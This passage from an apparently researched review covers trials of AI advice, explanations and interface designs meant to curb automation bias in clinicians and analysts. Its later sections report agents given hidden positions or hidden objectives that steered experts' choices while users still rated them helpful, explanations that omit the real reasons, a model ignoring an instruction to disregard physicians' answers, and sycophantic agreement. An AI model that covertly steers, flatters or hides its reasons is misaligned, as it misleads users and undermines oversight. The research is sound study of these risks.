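percentage points. This is positive whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming that people react in the same way to a less accurate AI. A developer who measured only average accuracy would therefore conclude that the explanation worked, although it made people worse at rejecting bad advice. Average accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the explanation would do more harm than good if the mistakes it caused were over 3.7 times as harmful as those it prevented. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

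In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of a wider range of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, regardless of the explanation given. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since physicians can compare an explanation with what they already know, while laypeople may form an opinion from the explanation itself.

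However, wrong advice could not have lowered the physicians' accuracy much, because working alone they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this to about 33%, although the AI itself was right about 79% of the time. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first. Explanations didn't improve their accuracy either. Their accuracy rose most with the prediction alone and least with the written explanation, though the difference was not significant. The written explanation did make their confidence match their accuracy more closely.

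Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. This is better evidence that experience helps, because both groups saw equally difficult images.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction before or after giving their own answer. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only about images that the AI also got right. Seeing the prediction first increased the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who received written explanations, the increase was 19 points.

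The physicians' result rests on very few people. Xu and colleagues divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is roughly four physicians. The measure also works poorly for such a hard task. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right would get both of two images wrong 78% of the time, and could still count as deferential. This would affect both orders equally, so it can't explain the increase, but it makes the measure less precise.

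The order of advice made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. In the published abstract, reproduced on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, the researchers conclude only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". They still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Trials of protective interfaces test this approach more directly.

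### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence for written explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

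Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which they followed over 90% of the time even when the reasoning contained mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning also helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on refusals don't show this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a brief explanation.

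The model also did better when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right compared with 75% for the brief answers. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for output quality. It disappeared when the researchers considered only cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, although this excluded the cases where the format mattered most.

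The ranked lists did worst. When a list's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. This is a concern for evaluative AI, which also presents several hypotheses, although, unlike these lists, it doesn't name a best answer.

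Spitzer and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues about when to give suggestions. They cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Early suggestions might therefore improve diagnosis overall while making the wrong ones harder to reject.

### Combining an explanation with private knowledge

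Explanations could be most useful to an operator who has information the system lacks. Experiments by the economist Alex Chan, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, suggest that people don't recognise this. In one experiment, an AI labelled a loan applicant "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

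This information should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants now knew that the label was probably too harsh if the gap was the reason for it, but might still be right if it wasn't. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. A doctor who has already arranged a follow-up ECG might similarly think she doesn't need to know why a QT warning appeared, even though knowing the reason would let her judge whether the ECG is an adequate response.

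In Chan's main experiment, participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to skip an explanation that might involve race or gender. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference almost vanished, so participants were probably avoiding an uncomfortable fact and not just extra reading. If operators have to request an explanation, they may not read it in the cases where it matters most.

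Intensive-care staff have described the kinds of knowledge a system is likely to miss. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven nurses and resident doctors at a hospital in Bristol, England. One doctor said that staff have to see patients in person to judge whether they can safely leave intensive care. A nurse pointed out that a blood pressure normal for most people can be abnormal for some groups of patients. Staff also considered whether the next ward had a suitable bed and enough nurses.

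The staff wanted evidence for each recommendation, with further detail in layers so that they could grasp the main points quickly. They thought explanations could draw attention to missed information but could also bias their judgment. Seven people are too few to represent a profession, and the interviews recorded what staff wanted, not what would improve their decisions. Still, their answers suggest that an explanation should state which data the system used, so that a nurse can tell whether those data included what she saw at the bedside.

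### Explanations that omit the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. The written explanations in Xu and colleagues' experiments were not reliably faithful, because one model made the diagnosis and a separate language model wrote the justification. When the first model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, the language model cited signs of melanoma, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". It rarely invented features, but it described ambiguous ones as evidence for the diagnosis.

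Explanations that software calculates after a prediction have a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes them as approximations that can change when the input changes slightly. Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

A language model can write out its reasoning while working towards an answer, but Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can also be unfaithful, which makes them of little use for verifying how the model reached its answer. In their own experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis alongside step-by-step reasoning that contained mistakes, so a doctor who found a mistake in the reasoning could not conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

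Rewarding an assistant for explanations that users find acceptable could make this problem worse, because the assistant might learn to leave out reasons users would question.

An unfaithful explanation does not always matter. If an AI picks an exit from a maze and shows a route to it, the route proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. Most high-consequence decisions can't be proved right this way. Suppose a parole model gives someone a high risk score mainly because of his postcode, but its explanation cites two previous convictions. An official can confirm the convictions and accept the score without learning that the postcode mattered. Checking the stated reasons protects her only if they are enough to justify the decision or the explanation also discloses the model's other reasons.

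### A drug warning that a doctor can check

Faithfulness is easier to achieve in simple prescribing software, where the rule that triggers a warning is the whole reason for it. Suppose a doctor orders clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient who takes citalopram, an antidepressant. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval. A poor explanation might read:

> Serious risk. After a comprehensive analysis of this patient's profile, we strongly advise against clarithromycin, because this combination could endanger the heart.

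A better one might read:

> Clarithromycin and citalopram both lengthen the QT interval. This warning appears for every patient with both drugs on file. The citalopram entry comes from a prescription dated 4 May. The rule does not check ECGs, potassium levels or doses. The warning does not apply if the patient has stopped citalopram, and a normal recent ECG lowers the risk.

Both explanations are in plain language, but the poor one gives the doctor no specific fact about the patient to look up. It also implies that the software examined the whole patient, when it only matched two names. The better explanation gives a fact with its source and date, so the doctor can ask whether the patient still takes citalopram. It also gives the rule that connects this fact to the warning, what the rule doesn't take into account, and what would change the advice. The doctor can check most of this in seconds.

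The developer of a statistical model could rarely state the rule so simply, and would have to make clear that the listed reasons were only an approximation. If the hospital had records of how often similar advice had been right, the explanation could include that too.

Both texts are invented, and only a trial could show whether the better one helps doctors reject bad warnings without also rejecting good ones. The better text is also too long for the short summary on a CDS Hooks card. Intensive-care staff would probably want the rest a click away, but Chan's participants often chose not to look at explanations, and a doctor on a busy shift may read only the summary. The summary should therefore include the fact most likely to change her mind, such as "Both drugs lengthen QT. This rule has not checked the patient's ECG or potassium."

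## Trials of interfaces meant to protect independent judgment

An explanation can't protect an operator who accepts the advice before thinking about it. Some researchers have therefore changed when the advice appears, what form it takes or who is responsible for the result. These changes can help people tell wrong advice from right, or just make them reluctant to accept any advice, which lowers accuracy when the AI is right.

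### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing adds a step to the interface that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. Each worker looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

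One forcing design asked workers for their own answer before showing the AI's suggestion. Another hid the suggestion until they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds to see it. For comparison, some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

| Result | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
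| AI wrong: worker followed it | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: worker found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: worker found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, workers still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having workers answer first works better than making them wait.

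Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, workers found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If w is the share of wrong suggestions, the net change in accuracy is

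19w − 5(1 − w)

percentage points, which is positive only if w is above about 21%. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points, assuming people reacted as these workers did. It could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did far more harm than rejecting right advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the average ratings were less unfavorable than this suggests. Workers found the forcing designs significantly more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the AI and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower.

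The benefit was also uneven across workers. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among workers who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, but the change was not significant.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians in a later trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. In the last block, physicians who formed their own view first were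 right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice. They must therefore have rejected at least 58% of its answers, yet most never reported that its performance had deteriorated. They seem to have disagreed with it case by case without concluding that the system was failing. Santoro proposes that operators watch for this kind of systemic failure, but the result suggests they may not be good at it.

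The researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block, which may explain why answering first didn't help. A physician who relied on a misleading cue would have started with a wrong answer of her own. The 13-point gap between the groups may also be partly due to chance, because so few physicians took part. Neely adds that 38% of them were still in training and that the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do.

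Neely recommends that organisations plant known errors among the cases their staff review, then count how many the staff catch. A hospital would need to ensure that no planted error reached a patient. Organisations can also monitor results across thousands of decisions, and may notice a decline that no individual reviewer could see.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Another approach is to warn people when particular advice is doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after their 2025 trial showed that physicians with AI training still followed flawed advice. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations.

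The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and GPT-5.1's confidence is 100% but the other models' are 90% and 65%, the average is 85% and the light is red.

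The physicians therefore still relied on automation to judge when to distrust automation. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also given the advice. Averaging the three ratings helps if the models make different mistakes, but if they all make the same one, the light may be orange or green when it should be red. Planted errors are also a favourable test of this method, because other models may spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves.

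A physician who rejects advice only because the light is red is simply deferring to a second system. But the light can also prompt her to examine the case herself, which is closer to what Qazi and colleagues intended. The average score doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, made better use of right advice or did both. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so either might account for most of the gain.

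Other evidence suggests that both cues could backfire. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI indicated high certainty. In another, telling clinicians how well the AI performed increased their trust in it. Qazi and colleagues used the accuracy figure to remind physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but a high figure might reassure them instead.

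### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller's evaluative AI presents evidence about several hypotheses without recommending any. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this "hypothesis-driven" approach with ordinary recommendations. They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from how much evidence they need before saying yes.

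Suppose an analyst examines files to identify people who have committed fraud. Her hit rate, H, is the share of fraudsters she identifies, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of innocent people she wrongly identifies. Her sensitivity (d′) and decision threshold (c) are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means she is better at telling fraudsters from innocent people. A positive c means she is cautious about saying yes, and a negative c means she says it readily.

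In this invented example, the analyst examines 200 files with each of two systems. Half the files belong to fraudsters.

| Result | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters identified (of 100) | 69 | 84 |
| Innocent people accused (of 100) | 16 | 31 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 153 | 153 |
| d′ | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| c | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Her accuracy and sensitivity are identical with both systems, but with recommendations she accuses nearly twice as many innocent people. Her accuracy stays the same only because half the files belong to fraudsters. If ten of 1,000 people were fraudsters, at the same rates she would accuse about 158 innocent people without recommendations and 307 with them, while catching only one or two more fraudsters. Her accuracy would fall from 84% to 69%. A trial with equal numbers of each kind of case can therefore miss a change that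 would matter greatly in practice.

Benk and Miller had 290 members of the British public do word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The AI's advice was 70% accurate. One group had no AI, a second received a plain recommendation, and a third received a recommendation with an explanation. A fourth received a recommendation and could explore alternative interpretations, and a fifth explored the evidence without a recommendation.

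The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but their thresholds did. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people given a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower for those also given an explanation. It was still 0.21 lower when people could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation. People given evidence but no recommendation had a threshold 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. They took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation.

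The case against explained recommendations is stronger than the case against plain ones. The thresholds with a plain recommendation and with evidence alone differed by 0.10, with standard errors of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. Participants were very cautious at baseline, with an estimated threshold of 1.16, so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. That could be an improvement in cancer screening, where a missed case may do more harm than a false alarm, but not in a criminal investigation. The interface changed how much evidence people required without anyone having decided that it should, which should worry designers.

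Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices. In their experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their thresholds were no different. The experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so the result may not apply to forensic analysts or doctors.

Signal detection theory can also show whether a remedy makes people better at rejecting wrong advice or only more suspicious of all advice. Here the hit rate, r, is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and the false-alarm rate, q, is the share of right ones they reject. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing raised r from 36% to 52% and q from roughly 28% to 33%, so d′, by the formula above, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Forcing seems to have made workers more willing to reject both kinds of suggestion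 and somewhat better at telling wrong ones from right ones, though they were still poor at telling them apart.

### Giving the first opinion

Asking the operator to answer first keeps the AI from influencing her initial judgment, but she may then influence the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others worked alone first and then consulted it. In both groups, the AI could compare the two analyses, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

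In Everett's study, physicians averaged 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that was not significant. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the analysis. Xu and colleagues also found no significant effect of order on final accuracy in their dermatology experiments. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, Everett's physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI's analysis came first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

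In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when physicians answered first, consulting the AI raised their decision scores in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. The trial planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians usually gained by accepting what it recommended. The trial is therefore weaker evidence of whether physicians can resist bad advice than of how well they use good advice.

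The physician's answers often influenced the AI's second opinion. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers, but it didn't always do so. A physician might then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it was partly repeating her own view. Developers could prevent this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until she has recorded that answer. Both opinions would then be independent, though the process would take more of the physician's time.

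Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, because an ordinary language model had barely helped physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring scheme. The design may well have helped, but the physicians in Everett's trial were also more likely to have used generative AI before. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in Goh's trial. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians in the same trial to either the collaborative design or the ordinary model.

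### Accountability for the decision

Organisations can also try to protect judgment by making people answer for their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that people who felt accountable for their performance showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

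A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not if the researchers had made them accountable.

Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*. This may be because pilots, unlike students in a laboratory, already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's instructions add little.

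Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several ways of dividing responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers. They analysed results from 96 physicians, with 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from it. The groups differed only in their messages about responsibility.

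| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminder improved accuracy by 12.5 points compared with no message (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Liu and Wu take this as evidence that liability alone doesn't overcome bias, but physicians may have already assumed they were fully responsible. A message in an online exercise also carries no threat of a lawsuit. The message about equal responsibility appeared to lower accuracy, though this result was not statistically significant.

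Physicians in the reminder and equal-responsibility groups agreed with the AI more often than those in the other two groups, and also revised their diagnoses more often. The reminder and equal-responsibility groups revised at similar rates, and all four groups started with similar accuracy, so physicians who received reminders must have made much better choices about which diagnoses to change. Liu and Wu suggest that reminders led physicians to check disagreements more carefully, while sharing responsibility led others to leave some of the work to the AI. Neither explanation is certain, because Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible physicians felt.

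They also report that the reminders brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with an average gap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap is surprisingly small, because even a physician who correctly judged that she had a 72% chance of being right on each case would typically be off by about 0.1 over ten cases by chance alone. The result needs replication before a hospital relies on it.

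### Why the same remedy gives different results

Jackson and colleagues' review offers little support for any particular protective design. Explanations were the most studied feature of the technology, but of the 13 studies that measured their effect on performance, five found improvement, six no effect and two harm. Only one study in the review tested the order of advice, and clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Another found that clinicians agreed with the AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described the situation neutrally. Designers who want to avoid pressuring operators might therefore prefer neutral wording, although more agreement is harmful only when the advice is wrong.

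The results for answering first probably conflict partly because the skill of the people relative to the AI varied between trials. An interface that makes the operator rely more on her own judgment can help only as far as that judgment is good. On the meals where the AI failed, Buçinca's workers could find the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, so they could gain by ignoring it. Everett's physicians were less accurate than the AI, and those who followed it often benefited. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, physicians had good reason to reject the AI's answers, but the evidence they had for forming their own was conflicting.

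Researchers also measure success in different ways. An interface that makes people reject every recommendation will score well if a trial counts only the wrong recommendations they accept, and one that makes them accept every recommendation will score well on average accuracy if the AI is good. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, but only five of the 45 studies measured all three.

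The remedies might also become less effective over time. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they used it. Liu and Wu warn that physicians could grow tired of reminders about responsibility. Requiring doctors to answer first could also fail if they learned to type a hasty diagnosis just to see the AI's advice. A hospital could check for this by measuring whether the accuracy of doctors' first answers declined after the software was introduced.

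## Influence of AI agents and chat assistants that only advise

Most trials of explanations and interfaces use cases with a right answer, so researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice. But professionals also make many choices that have more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert makes these choices while the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Three researchers tested this assumption by randomly assigning opinions to an agent and observing whether experts adopted them.

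### A trial with randomly assigned opinions

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to extend its subsidised advisory service for members to every farm or end it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Participants worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

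Along the way they had to make four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026) sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms' output levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much output changed over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't
- estimate the effect for all member farms, or only for those enrolled
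- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table shows the four effects the researchers had registered as their main outcomes.

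| Outcome | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | 53 points | < 0.001 |
| Making a particular final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The 72-point effect restates the 86% figure. It is the difference between how often people choose an option when the agent favours it (86%) and when the agent favours the alternative (14%). The effect is more striking among people who had already taken a position. According to the German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed.

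The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. But the agent could influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four earlier decisions shaped the estimate that participants compared with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

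Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. They weren't necessarily deceiving themselves, since someone who accepts a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own, and people asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where those reasons came from. But a manager reading the written justifications could not have told how much the agent had contributed. Participants' confidence would not have helped either, because those who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

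### Honest persuasion as a limit case of non-coercion

The agent didn't force, threaten, penalise or rush anyone, and it falsified nothing. Participants approved the work, could reject any suggestion and had formal authority over every decision. A coin flip still determined most of the analytical decisions.

It is harder to say whether the agent tricked the participants. KIberblick reports that, in the researchers' view, the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. A lawyer also argues for one side, but everyone in court knows which side she represents, whereas none of the participants suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude would probably permit most of the agent's individual statements, since they were honest arguments.

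One-sided but honest advice is therefore a borderline case under the non-coercion invariant. A stricter version would require an adviser to give the best case for each option whenever more than one is defensible. An inspector could check compliance by reading transcripts. To test whether this requirement makes users more independent, developers could repeat the trial's method, assigning the agent's position at random and measuring how much it influences users' choices.

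Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026. In the trial, 233 people consulted an AI about everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they raised preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the participants still called these advisers helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor test for manipulation.

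### Better analyses that look alike

The agent also seems to have made the analyses better. 凤凰网 reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the people who worked without the agent had chosen to, so they may have differed in skill or effort. The gap in flaws is large enough that the agent probably accounts for some of it, but the trial can't show how much.

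Both options were defensible, so an analyst with limited time might reasonably accept the agent's choice of measure and spend her effort elsewhere. The danger comes from many analysts doing the same. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had picked each option at random, any particular combination would have appeared in about 3% of runs.

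Suppose many teams use an agent that always favours the same four analytical options, and each team follows it 86% of the time on each decision, independently. The share of teams that make all four choices the agent's way is

0.86⁴ ≈ 55%,

compared with 6% if they chose at random. Someone reading their reports might take the agreement for independent confirmation. The real share could be lower, because an agent without hidden instructions may argue less insistently. The researchers themselves warn of this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

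### Limits of the trial and proposed remedies

The trial used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the field, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have had stronger views about how to measure productivity. 凤凰网 reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. The trial had no human adviser for comparison. The Greek teachers who graded exercises were misled almost as much by a mark labelled as a colleague's, so a persuasive co-worker might have swayed participants as much as the agent did.

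The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The 72-point effect is too large for flexible analysis to explain much of it, but the result for the final recommendation was borderline and calls for more caution.

The researchers suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. In the trial, the agent stated its position first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Asking for the user's opinion first would probably help somewhat. When the agent disagreed with people who had already taken a position, they ended up agreeing with it 60% of the time, compared with 86% overall. But these may have been the people who knew most, and physicians who answered first in earlier trials did not consistently do better.

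The researchers also want organisations to identify which decisions need a person's independent judgment and to allow time for it. Turner would instruct the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why an analyst might choose differently, and would want to know how the alternatives change the conclusions. The trial's four decisions allow 16 combinations, and an agent could easily run them all. The choices would hardly matter if 15 combinations gave the same recommendation, but if eight gave a different one, the board would know that the answer depended on judgment, regardless of who made the choices.

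### Delegated judgment in everyday conversations

Outside experiments, people often ask an AI to decide for them. In *Who's In Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers or her actions conflict with her values. A person's real values are rarely clear from a conversation log, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

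| Type of potential | What it means | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | the AI could lead the user to false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | the user delegates moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | the user delegates value-laden decisions or actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

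Users asked Claude what to do, or asked it to write a message to a partner, and accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude usually didn't pressure them. Some sent the message and regretted it. In false-belief cases, Claude most often agreed too readily with something the user already suspected. These users could refuse the advice, and most had requested it, so a rule against coercion would not have protected them.

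Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgments or against their own values. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, perhaps because those users hadn't discovered the mistake. The ratings came only from users who chose to give feedback, and they may not be typical. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could still reward conversations that users later regret.

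Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The lowest reported rates are also sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 6,000 as severe action distortion, that alone would account for the reported rate.

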